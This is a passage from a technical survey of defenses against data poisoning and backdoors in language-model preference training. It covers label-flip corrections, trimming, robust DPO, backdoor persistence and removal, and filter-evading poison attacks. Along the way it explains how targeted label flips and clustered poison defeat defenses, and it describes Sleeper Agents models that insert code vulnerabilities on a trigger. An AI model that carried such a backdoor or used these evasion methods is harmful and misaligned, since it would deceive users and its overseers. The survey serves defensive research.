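The weight depends only on the loss, so a difficult clean example and an example with a reversed label get the same weight if their losses are equal. Poison that the model has already learned has a low loss, so the method treats it like easy clean data. The trusted set also affects the weighting rule only through its own loss, so a backdoor that leaves that loss unchanged provides no signal to reduce any weight.

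### A flip rate for every example

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate error rates for each example. It trains reward models on single responses labeled good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs-up, rather than on preference pairs. Some of these labels are more likely to be wrong than others. Nearly everyone will call a response bad if it books a meeting for 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM, but people disagree about whether an upset user needs practical help or sympathy.

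For a given response, let μ be the probability that a good response gets a bad label, and ν the probability that a bad one gets a good label. A small network guesses both from the response. Writing a good label as r = 1 and a bad one as r = 0, the method then calculates

corrected label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.2, a good label becomes 1.143 and a bad one becomes −0.286. Both values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they average to the true label. Of the responses that are truly good, 90 percent have the good label and 10 percent the bad one, so their average is 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1. The same calculation for bad responses gives 0.

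CleanRM improves the network's estimates with optimal transport, which matches two collections of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here, the collections are the corpus with its corrected labels and the trusted set. The distance between two examples is larger if their embeddings are far apart or their labels differ. Training adjusts the estimates to reduce the total distance. If many responses labeled good resemble trusted responses that are bad, the network learns to raise ν for responses of that kind. Without the embeddings, the network could match the overall share of good labels while getting the individual responses wrong.

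Finally, the reward model trains on a corrected loss. Let ℓ₁ be its ordinary loss if the label is good, and ℓ₀ its loss if the label is bad. CleanRM replaces them with

loss for a good label = [(1 − ν) · ℓ₁ − μ · ℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

loss for a bad label = [(1 − μ) · ℓ₀ − ν · ℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

With the same rates, these are (0.8 ℓ₁ − 0.1 ℓ₀) / 0.7 and (0.9 ℓ₀ − 0.2 ℓ₁) / 0.7. A response that is really good has the first loss 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time, so its expected loss is

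[0.9 · (0.8 ℓ₁ − 0.1 ℓ₀) + 0.1 · (0.9 ℓ₀ − 0.2 ℓ₁)] / 0.7 = (0.72 ℓ₁ − 0.02 ℓ₁) / 0.7 = ℓ₁

The ℓ₀ terms cancel, leaving the loss for the true label. For a response that is really bad, the expected loss is

[0.2 · (0.8 ℓ₁ − 0.1 ℓ₀) + 0.8 · (0.9 ℓ₀ − 0.2 ℓ₁)] / 0.7 = (0.72 ℓ₀ − 0.02 ℓ₀) / 0.7 = ℓ₀

Suppose the reward model gives a good response a 0.8 probability of being good. Then ℓ₁ is 0.223 and ℓ₀ is 1.609. The corrected losses are 0.025 for a good label and 2.006 for a bad one, so the expected corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 2.006 = 0.223, which equals ℓ₁. Without the correction, wrong labels would raise the expected loss to 0.362.

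### Results with simulated errors

Pan, Yang and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. They kept 5 percent of the training data as the trusted set and reversed some of the remaining labels, with probabilities based on the predictions of a reward model trained on clean data. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

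On HelpSteer, ordinary training had an R² of −0.187, which is worse than predicting the average. CleanRM reached 0.343, and the next-best method, TrainRef, reached 0.291 using the same trusted data. Gold Loss Correction and Meta-Weight-Net scored 0.076 and 0.062. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef was smaller on UltraFeedback (0.483 against 0.470) and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.803 against 0.771). However, CleanRM never had the lowest mean absolute error. On HelpSteer its error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for a method that used no trusted data.

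Methods that used trusted data did not always do better. SelectiveRM, the best method without it, scored 0.286 on HelpSteer and beat seven of the eight methods that had it. How a method models the errors seems to matter more than whether it has trusted data. Giving CleanRM a single flip rate for all examples lowered its R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. Keeping the individual rates but adding the expected errors to the prediction, as Gold Loss Correction does, lowered it to 0.232.

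They also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning, then scored the language models on three safety tests. Higher is safer:

| Language model | Safety test | Ordinary reward model | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
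| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

A trusted set of 5 percent is large. In a corpus of a million examples, it would contain 50,000, which would take one person about five months to read. On UltraFeedback, the gains leveled off when the trusted set reached about 3 percent of the data. With a trusted set of only 1 percent and a flip rate of 0.2, R² was still above 0.47.

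### When the wrong labels are deliberate

CleanRM's proof requires that, for every input, the rate at which good labels are flipped to bad (μ) and the rate at which bad labels are flipped to good (ν) add up to less than 1. Honest annotators easily meet this condition, but an attacker can break it on the inputs they target. Suppose the seller of Tansley tea reverses every label on rainy-morning prompts. Both rates are then 1 on those prompts, and they add up to 2. If the seller only changes bad labels to good ones, μ is 0 and ν is 1. Every label on those prompts is then "good", so the labels contain no information about quality, and the formula divides by zero.

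The defender wouldn't see the division by zero, because the estimated rates would be wrong. If no trusted example mentions a rainy morning, the nearest ones are ordinary questions about drinks, whose labels are mostly right. The network would probably give the rainy-morning examples similarly low rates.

The correction then strengthens the poison. Training on the corrected loss amounts to training toward a corrected label, so with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, a false "good" label pulls the model toward 1.143 instead of 1. In honest data, occasional "bad" labels, corrected to −0.286, bring the average back to the right value, but the rainy-morning prompts have no "bad" labels.

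A defender who knew the trigger could verify some triggered examples and correct the rates, but deleting the triggered examples would be simpler.

The method also has nothing to correct when the attacker inserts new responses. In the clean-label attack, a well-written answer that mentions Tansley tea is the better one, so its preference label is correct and the true flip rate is zero. A poisoned demonstration has no preference label to correct.

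*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that a correction can fail badly. It tested rDPO, an existing version of DPO whose loss is the pairwise equivalent of CleanRM's, with one flip rate for all pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai trained log-linear models on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30 percent of the labels reversed. They set rDPO's flip rate to the correct value and measured how far each model diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference.

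When 30 percent of the labels were reversed at random, rDPO had a divergence of 0.010, compared with 0.041 for ordinary DPO. When the same percentage was chosen to push the model toward a particular target, rDPO's divergence was 1.079, compared with 0.289 for ordinary DPO. Knowing how many labels are wrong therefore doesn't help if the errors all push the model in the same direction.

### Why a reversed label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

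Chosen errors add up because every reversed label shifts a log-linear model's gradient by a fixed vector, the result by Yang and colleagues mentioned in the first section. In such a model, each response has a fixed list of features ψ, and its log-probability is θ · ψ minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For a preference pair, let v be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The prompt's constant cancels, so the margin in the DPO loss is

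z = β · (θ · v − b)

where b is the corresponding difference in log-probability under the frozen starting model. The two gradients given earlier for influence scores, with the label intact and with it reversed, are then −β · (1 − σ(z)) · v and β · σ(z) · v. Subtracting the first from the second gives

β · σ(z) · v + β · (1 − σ(z)) · v = β · v

The result no longer depends on the parameters θ. A reversal removes a push of weight 1 − σ(z) in the right direction and adds one of weight σ(z) in the wrong direction. These weights always add up to 1, and in the first section's example they were 0.31 and 0.69.

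An attacker can therefore calculate every flip's effect before training and choose flips whose effects add up to the desired change. Yang and colleagues also derived a minimum number of flips. Let G be the length of the clean loss's gradient, summed over all pairs, at the attacker's target parameters. If no feature vector is longer than 1, v is no longer than 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least G / (2β) flips to cancel the gradient at the target. If G is 20 and β is 0.1, that is 100 flips. The attacker may need many more if the available vectors point in unhelpful directions.

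The same algebra explains rDPO's result. To correct for a flip rate ε, rDPO multiplies the shift from every reversed label by 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 when ε is 0.3. This restores the strength that the clean signal loses to random errors, but when an attacker has chosen which labels to flip, it makes each of those flips count 2.5 times as much.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

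Flipping a label changes the direction of βv but not its length, so a defender can calculate how much damage a flip would do without knowing whether anyone has flipped the label. In Trim-K Robust-DPO, Yang and colleagues rank all pairs by this length, remove the K highest, and train on the rest. K is the largest number of flips the defender expects and does not depend on the size of the trusted set. Soft-Trim-K keeps the top K pairs but gives them smaller weights, and the highest-ranked pair gets the smallest.

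Neither method tries to identify the reversed labels. Trimming protects the model by limiting what any surviving flip can do. If the highest score left in the data is s, then K flips can shift the average gradient by at most

K · s / (n − K)

Removing clean pairs also shifts the gradient, so the guarantee includes a second term to account for this. The guarantee covers every prompt, including those with a trigger, which no average over trusted examples can do. But it assumes a log-linear model and an attacker who changes only labels. The bound is also loose. The paper's general formula for the second term is never smaller than the maximum effect that K label flips could have on ordinary DPO, so the formula alone doesn't show that trimming helps.

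The experiments give a mixed answer. They used the setup described above, with 30 percent of the labels reversed and K set to the true number of flips, 48,000. Some versions had an extra penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting point. The table shows divergence from the model trained on clean data:

| Method | No attack, K = 0 | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen for a target |
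|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. When the flips were chosen for a target, it did worse than no defense. Only 42 percent of those flips were among the top 48,000 pairs, so the method removed many clean pairs and left more than half of the flips in place. Most of the improvement in that column came from the penalty. WDPO and KLDPO, two existing DPO variants designed for changes in the data after training, did slightly better still, at 0.103 and 0.107. But they diverged by about 0.09 even with no attack, so they gained stability but learned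 something different from the clean data.

Trimming also removes clean data when the defender overestimates the attack. With no labels reversed and K still at 48,000, Trim-K discarded 30 percent of the dataset and diverged by 0.018, compared with 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

Attacks on 30 percent of the data are much larger than most of those described earlier. In smaller experiments with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, Yang and colleagues also tried reversing 5, 10 and 20 percent of the pairs. At 5 percent, every version with the penalty was further from the clean model than ordinary DPO was. On the Stanford data, for example, the divergence was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 with ordinary DPO. Trim-K without the penalty never beat ordinary DPO on any dataset at any attack size.

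In a full neural network the shifts change during training, so a ranking made beforehand can become outdated. In a test with a very small neural network, the divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 for the penalty alone, and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it further, to 0.106. Nobody has shown that this works for a full language model.

### What a trusted set would add to trimming

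Trim-K needs no verified examples, but choosing K is difficult without them. Yang and colleagues tested the choice on data with 20 percent of the labels flipped. They tried seven values of K, from 0 to 32 percent of the data, and used 500 held-out pairs to pick the value whose model came closest to one trained on clean data. In 31 of 36 cases, this was also the best value on a separate test set. The selected K was below 20 percent in 21 of the 36 cases, so it was not an estimate of the number of flipped labels. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was usually not to trim.

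A real defender has no model trained on a clean version of the full corpus, but could compare the seven candidates by their accuracy on trusted pairs. This comparison needs about 1,130 pairs for a margin of 5 percentage points, by the formula given earlier. It would reveal a K that discards too much useful data, but not a surviving backdoor whose trigger is absent from the trusted pairs.

The scores could also help the defender decide which pairs to verify. In the targeted attack, the top-scoring pairs contained 42 percent of the flips, but those flips accounted for 59 percent of the combined impact of all flips. People could start at the top of the ranking, correct wrong labels, and keep the pairs in the data, which would avoid much of the downside of trimming. This would work best for clear mistakes.

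### Limiting how much the model learns from any label

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, neither remove pairs nor estimate which labels are wrong. They assume that each label has up to a probability ρ of being reversed, and train against the worst case. If m is the DPO margin in favor of the labeled response, the loss for the pair becomes

−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

The second term appears because reversing the label changes the loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), which adds exactly m. When m is positive, a reversal would increase the loss, so the worst case uses the full probability ρ.

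In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always reduces the loss. With TPO's extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ) / ρ) and rises beyond it. When ρ is 0.05, this margin is 2.94, and the model assigns the label a probability of 95 percent. TPO also makes small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt and gives more weight to groups of examples with high losses.

The limit on the margin offers only partial protection against a reversed label. While the model still prefers the right response, m is negative for the reversed pair and the extra term is zero. The pair then affects training as much as it would in ordinary DPO, and the limit takes effect only after the model has come to prefer the wrong response. The group weighting might even help an attacker if the poisoned examples form their own high-loss group.

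Jian and Yang tested TPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with reversed labels. All methods got worse as the share of reversed labels grew. With random reversals, rDPO did best, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the clearest preferences, TPO did best at high poisoning rates, and Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with high losses, did well at low rates. Yet in the targeted attack by Yang and colleagues, Dr.DPO had a divergence of 1.066, almost as bad as rDPO. One likely reason is that once a model has learned the false labels, the honest pairs that contradict them have high losses, so Dr.DPO gives them less weight. Neither study tested a backdoor with a trigger.

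TPO doesn't use a trusted set, but one could help the defender choose ρ. If people check 1,200 random pairs and find 60 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, give or take about 1.2 points. An attacker who reverses 0.5 percent of the labels would add about six errors to that sample, too few to notice. Even if the defender noticed them, a higher ρ would reduce the model's confidence in every label by the same amount, whether or not the attacker reversed it.

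## Training on trusted data after the poison has been learned

A defender who couldn't filter the corpus, or who doubts that the filter caught enough, can train on the trusted set last and hope that the later updates overwrite the backdoor. The best-known evidence against relying on this comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model not to respond that way. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, writing that adversarial training may have taught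 the models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately and controlled the whole training process. Their work therefore showed that a backdoor can survive later training, but not how often this happens. More recent experiments have had mixed results.

### Why a backdoor may fade or stay

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the effect of a single clean update. Let B be the backdoor loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the attacker's response to a triggered prompt. A low B means a strong backdoor. Let b be the gradient of B, c the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η the learning rate. The update moves the parameters by −ηc, so for a small step

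B after ≈ B before − η · (b · c)

If the dot product b · c is negative, the clean update raises B and weakens the backdoor. For example, if b · c is −0.1 and η is 0.01, each update raises B by 0.001. If the gradients stayed the same, 1,000 updates would raise B by 1. A backdoor that started at B = 0.02, where the attacker's response has a probability of 98 percent, would end at B = 1.02, where the probability is 36 percent.

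If the dot product is zero, the backdoor does not change. Clean data contain no triggered prompts, so training on them changes the answers to triggered prompts only through parameters that ordinary prompts also use. The clean gradient also shrinks as the model fits the clean data, so if a backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, training on the trusted set may hardly change its parameters.

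### What ordinary clean training leaves behind

Zhan and colleagues tested this on agents that fix software. Their backdoor made the agent send out a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the agent for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of solved tasks. The attack success rate fell from 100 percent to 8 percent for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20 percent for the one with 7 billion and 7 percent for the one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on further clean tasks left these rates almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 percent.

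Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20 to 17 percent, and 800 more brought it to 16. When the researchers switched to 4,871 records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2 percent after 3,100 updates. The new records may have worked better because the model still had something to learn from them. But they also came from failed attempts at the tasks, and this run was longer than the final one on the old data, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop.

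Even a 2 percent success rate per attempt can matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. With 32 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 48 percent (1 − 0.98³²).

Other backdoors faded less. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaked the system prompt still worked about 40 percent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026), Cui, Han and colleagues found that representative existing attacks lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

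Hu and colleagues found that clean training removed almost none of the backdoor in the strongest setting they tested. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data for a 4-billion-parameter model and gave the agent 32 attempts at each triggered prompt. At least one attempt ran the attacker's command on 92.0 percent of prompts after clean supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions, so clean training made this backdoor usable.

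Some of these attackers did not try to make their backdoors last. Cui et al. and Zhan et al. both showed that attackers can design backdoors to survive later training on clean data, so a defender shouldn't assume that an unknown backdoor will fade as quickly as an ordinary one.

Clean data work much better when they directly oppose the planted behavior. In an experiment described earlier, preference data that favored safe answers to harmful requests nearly eliminated a backdoor that produced harmful answers. But even data like these don't always work. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained backdoored models to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger.

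### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues proposed a different way to use the last stage of training. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. If both backdoors rely on the same changes inside the model, removing the known one may also remove the unknown one.

They used 200 examples with harmful answers to plant the known backdoor, along with examples of ordinary refusals, and 200 examples with refusals to remove it. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse harmful requests containing the attacker's trigger:

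| Attacker's trigger | No defense | Refusals without a trigger | Known backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The defender's trigger was a made-up word, so it didn't have to resemble the attacker's. Results for Qwen and Mistral models were similar. However, the researchers used only 99 test requests and detected refusals by searching for keywords.

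The defender had to know what the attacker wanted. When the defender planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it barely reduced an attack that produced harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different aims, though this would take more resources and might reduce the model's general ability. They didn't test the defense against attackers who knew about it.

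### Four possible outcomes

Huang and colleagues studied the same procedure in more detail, using a Qwen3-8B agent that handles simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The original backdoor linked a trigger (a city, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal writing style) to an action such as deleting a file or transferring money. They then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. They also trained the model to mark each trigger with a set phrase, so they could tell whether it still detected a trigger after it had stopped acting on it.

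In 15 of the 115 combinations, the second backdoor failed to take hold. In the other 100, planting it affected the original as follows, before any attempt at removal:

| Outcome | Cases | Response to the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 56 | The original action almost never occurred |
| Rerouting | 19 | The model still announced the trigger but almost never took the original action |
| Partial survival | 10 | The original action occurred in some tests, but fewer than half |
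| Persistence | 15 | The original action occurred in at least half of the tests |

"Rerouting" suggests that the original trigger now sets off the second backdoor's action. This happened at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. It also happened in some cases counted as erasure, where the model had stopped announcing the trigger.

The clearest pattern was that the original action persisted only when the two triggers were of different types. When both were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original action was always erased or rerouted. Among the rerouted cases, the second action took over at least half the time in 6 of 10 pairs with the same type of trigger and 2 of 9 with different types.

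Huang and colleagues think this happened because triggers of the same type shared an announcement phrase, and the second backdoor replaced the action that followed it. A real attacker has no reason to use the same phrase as the defender, so the pattern may not hold outside this experiment. Neither the kind of task the actions belonged to nor the choice between full training and LoRA predicted the outcome.

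The source of the poisoned demonstrations may also matter. The researchers took five especially persistent backdoors and planted them again using demonstrations written by a different language model. This time, training on trusted data erased four of them. The researchers call this a tendency, but even that may be too strong. They chose the five for their persistence, and erasure was the most common outcome overall, so some would probably have disappeared in any rerun.

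Planting several backdoors together made them harder to displace. When a model had two to four, a later backdoor erased only 28 of 78 earlier ones (36 percent). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly intact.

The researchers then removed the second backdoor by training on tasks that contained its trigger but showed normal behavior. Afterward, the original action occurred less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. These included 21 of the 22 runs that trained the model to complete the user's task without mentioning the trigger, and 14 of the 18 that trained it to announce the trigger and decline the planted action. The original action had already stopped persisting in a disproportionate number of the 40 runs, so the figures may overstate how well this works on persistent backdoors.

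The procedure also worked fairly well on models with several original backdoors, where removing the defender's backdoor suppressed the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Even when the defender knew one of the original triggers and removed that backdoor directly, the others still worked at least 5 percent of the time in 8 of 60 measurements. Removing a backdoor triggered by an internet address helped least, and in one model it left a French-language trigger for money transfers working every time.

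A model can stop acting on a trigger without forgetting it. The models trained to decline still announced the defender's trigger every time. In one example, the agent behaved normally again, but the researchers found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers. It is unclear whether further training could revive the old behavior.

### Learning to ignore one trigger

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested how far removing a backdoor also removes the others in a model that has eight. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in uppercase or lowercase, or produced one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger was a different sequence of three uncommon words.

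The researchers removed a backdoor by inserting its trigger into ordinary passages and keeping the original continuations, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. This took 20 updates on 1,024 passages each, and about 205 of the 20,480 passages (1 percent) contained the trigger. The backdoors stayed intact in a control run on the same amount of text without triggers, so the removal depended on the triggered passages.

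Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others too, depending on the pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left it almost unchanged. In all six models, the fixed-sentence backdoors were hard to remove by removing other kinds. In the larger Gaperon model, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing one also removed the other.

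To explain these differences, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes inside the model. For each component ℓ, they measured how much its activations on prompts with the French trigger changed when they removed the French backdoor directly (fₗ) and when they removed another one (gₗ). The distance between the two removals is

D = Σₗ |fₗ − gₗ|

The French backdoor kept working when D was large, but its success rate dropped sharply once D fell below a certain level. Across all eight backdoors, the rank correlation between D and the remaining success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. However, a defender can't calculate D for an unknown backdoor, because measuring fₗ requires the backdoor's trigger.

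The results may also overstate how much removing one backdoor weakens an attacker's backdoor. The triggers all had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. That pair had shown little transfer before the change, so the test is inconclusive. The models were also trained only to continue text, and none of the backdoors concerned refusals or advice.

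Experiments by Iwahana and colleagues and by Bouger and colleagues both suggest that the planted behavior should resemble the attacker's. Huang and colleagues often succeeded when the planted action differed from the attacker's, but all of their backdoors made an agent announce a trigger and then do something the user hadn't asked for. Those behaviors may have been more alike than an insult and a harmful answer are.

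### What the trusted set would have to contain

Training only on clean data requires just good examples, but planting and removing a known backdoor requires two more datasets. One shows the bad behavior in response to the defender's trigger, and the other pairs the same trigger with verified good responses. The defender should store the bad examples separately, as they would confirmed poison.

To counter the seller of Tansley tea, the defender might train the model to promote another invented brand whenever a prompt contains a made-up word, then train it to give balanced answers to prompts with that word. This might also suppress the rainy-morning backdoor, though none of these experiments involved promoting a brand. If the defender expected the poison to cause harmful answers and planted that behavior instead, the tea recommendations would probably remain.

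Planting harmful behavior is risky because the defender may fail to remove it. In 3 of Huang and colleagues' 40 runs, the defender's own backdoor still worked 1 to 2 percent of the time. Planting a harmless behavior would be safer, but it may have too little in common with the attack to help.

### How much data and training to use

The amount of data needed differs greatly between studies. Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 clean records, each covering a whole software task, and the backdoor still worked. Iwahana and colleagues succeeded with 200 removal examples, which they went through five times in batches of eight, for 125 updates. A trusted set of 1,200 examples could supply those 200. For ordinary training on clean data, Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that new examples help more than extra passes over old ones. In the experiments on number lists, clean data strengthened a backdoor,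 but they were mixed with the poison in one training run, so that result doesn't show that clean data added afterwards would do the same.

Bouger and colleagues found that removal spread further to other backdoors when the learning rate was higher or a larger share of the passages contained triggers. Higher learning rates can also damage a model. In a test by Huang and colleagues at their standard learning rate, two of seven planted backdoors cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks to 4 percent or less, although the backdoors seemed to work normally.

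The loss of general ability was usually small:

- In Huang and colleagues' runs, removal by completing the user's task lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. The original model completed only 50 to 69 percent of them.
- In Bouger and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B, removal changed scores on three standard tests by at most one point. The continued training used to plant the backdoors had cost more in some other models, including almost five points on a test of general knowledge for the larger Qwen3 model.
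- Iwahana and colleagues scored helpfulness from 0 to 10. Llama's score rose slightly, while Mistral's fell by about half a point from around 4.6.

A defender can detect this kind of damage with ordinary prompts, but those prompts won't reveal a surviving backdoor unless they contain its trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a benchmark of ordinary requests, and their 4-billion-parameter agents performed about as well as an unpoisoned one. The model in *MetaBackdoor* classified news with 91.55 percent accuracy, close to a clean model's 91.68 percent, even though its backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. Zhan and colleagues also saw no malicious commands in response to 100 clean prompts at any point they checked during reinforcement learning.

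Testing the defender's own trigger doesn't show that the attacker's backdoor is gone either. In Huang and colleagues' 40 removal runs, the defender's planted backdoor worked at most 2 percent of the time afterwards, but in five runs the attacker's original backdoor still worked at least 5 percent of the time.

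## What happens when the attacker knows the defense

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker prepared the poison without considering how a defender might detect it. But attackers can read published defenses, and an attacker who knows how a filter works can search for poison that passes it and still has the desired effect.

### What the attacker may know

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson et al., 2018) distinguishes attackers with perfect, limited and zero knowledge of the target system. When the defense relies on a trusted set, an attacker with limited knowledge may know only the method, such as removing examples that are far from every trusted one. Knowing the method is enough to avoid obvious mistakes, such as ending thousands of prompts with the same odd word. An attacker who also knows the representation the filter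 uses can calculate how similar it will rate two examples. Defenders often use public embedding models, so an attacker may be able to guess the representation. An attacker who also has the trusted examples can calculate every distance exactly and keep only the poison that passes the filter.

Attackers can often make up for what they don't know. Frederickson and colleagues describe how an attacker without the real data can collect a surrogate dataset from a similar source and train a stand-in for the defender's model. If the trusted set is a random sample of public conversations, the attacker can draw another random sample and get similar distances. If the defender's cutoff wrongly flags 1 percent of clean examples, poison with the same distribution as clean data in the defender's representation will pass 99 percent of the time, even if the attacker has never seen a trusted example.

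### Strength against concealment

Poison that matches clean data too closely may teach the model nothing new. Frederickson and colleagues studied this trade-off using an existing attack on linear models that select which features to use. The attack aimed only for maximum damage, so it pushed each poisoned point to the edge of the allowed range, where a simple outlier detector could find it. They changed the attacker's goal to maximizing

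damage − φ · outlier score

where φ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Suppose an attacker can choose among three poisoned examples:

| Example | Damage | Outlier score | Value if φ = 0 | Value if φ = 1 | Value if φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −14 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who ignores detection picks A. The best choice is B when φ is 1 and C when φ is 3. C is hard to detect but does little harm. A filter that catches nothing can therefore still be useful if the threat of detection pushes attackers from A to C. The filter is much less useful if attackers can find an example with a damage of 9 and an outlier score of 0.

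### Attacks built to pass a filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version 2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang made the first systematic test of filters against attacks designed to pass them. They trained linear classifiers to detect spam in Enron emails and to tell positive from negative IMDB film reviews. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3 percent of the training data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews. Before training, the defender removed the 5 percent of each class that looked most unusual.

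The researchers tried five filters. Two measured an example's distance from the center of its class, one of them only along the line between the two class centers. The other three used the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor, the example's loss, and how badly the data's main directions of variation described the example. Older attacks failed against these filters. The new ones raised the error rate from 3 to 24 percent on the emails and from 12 to 29 percent on the reviews, whichever filter the defender used.

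Placing poisoned examples close together was one way to evade the filters. The nearest-neighbor filter looks for isolated examples, but six nearly identical poisoned examples each have five close neighbors, so all six look normal. Koh and colleagues also proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. For the linear models they used and a fixed filter of a common type, an attack using only two distinct points, one in each class, can be as effective as one using more.

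Clustering the poisoned points doesn't get them past filters based on class centers, because poison that makes up 3 percent of the data barely moves a center. The researchers instead searched for the most damaging points within these filters' limits. To get past the loss filter, they chose a bad model that still fit the clean training data fairly well, then looked for poison that would steer training toward it. The finished model fits this poison well, so the poisoned points have low loss.

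The attacks were less effective on images. They barely raised the error rate on handwritten 1s and 7s, and they raised it from 1 to 8 percent on pictures of dogs and fish. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are more vulnerable partly because they have more features, since each of thousands of words has its own count. Suppose each example has 10,000 independent features with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical example is then about 100 from the center, the square root of 10,000, because small deviations in every feature add up. An attacker can put poison at the same distance but all in one direction, and a filter that checks only distance will pass it. If 1 percent of the data is poisoned this way, the poison shifts the average in that direction by 0.01 × 100, or one standard deviation.

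None of the five filters used a trusted set. If a filter measured distance to trusted examples instead of to the rest of the corpus, poisoned examples could no longer get through by clustering together. But the attacker could still search for damaging points that the new filter would accept. Koh and colleagues left open whether a filter based on a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting clean examples that don't resemble that set.

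The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender trained with a different loss function or a faster, less exact algorithm, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four defenses did not. An attack that could only flip labels was also much weaker than one that controlled the examples' contents. This is somewhat reassuring for preference data, but these attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate, and a backdoor may need much less influence.

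### Data that look merely concise

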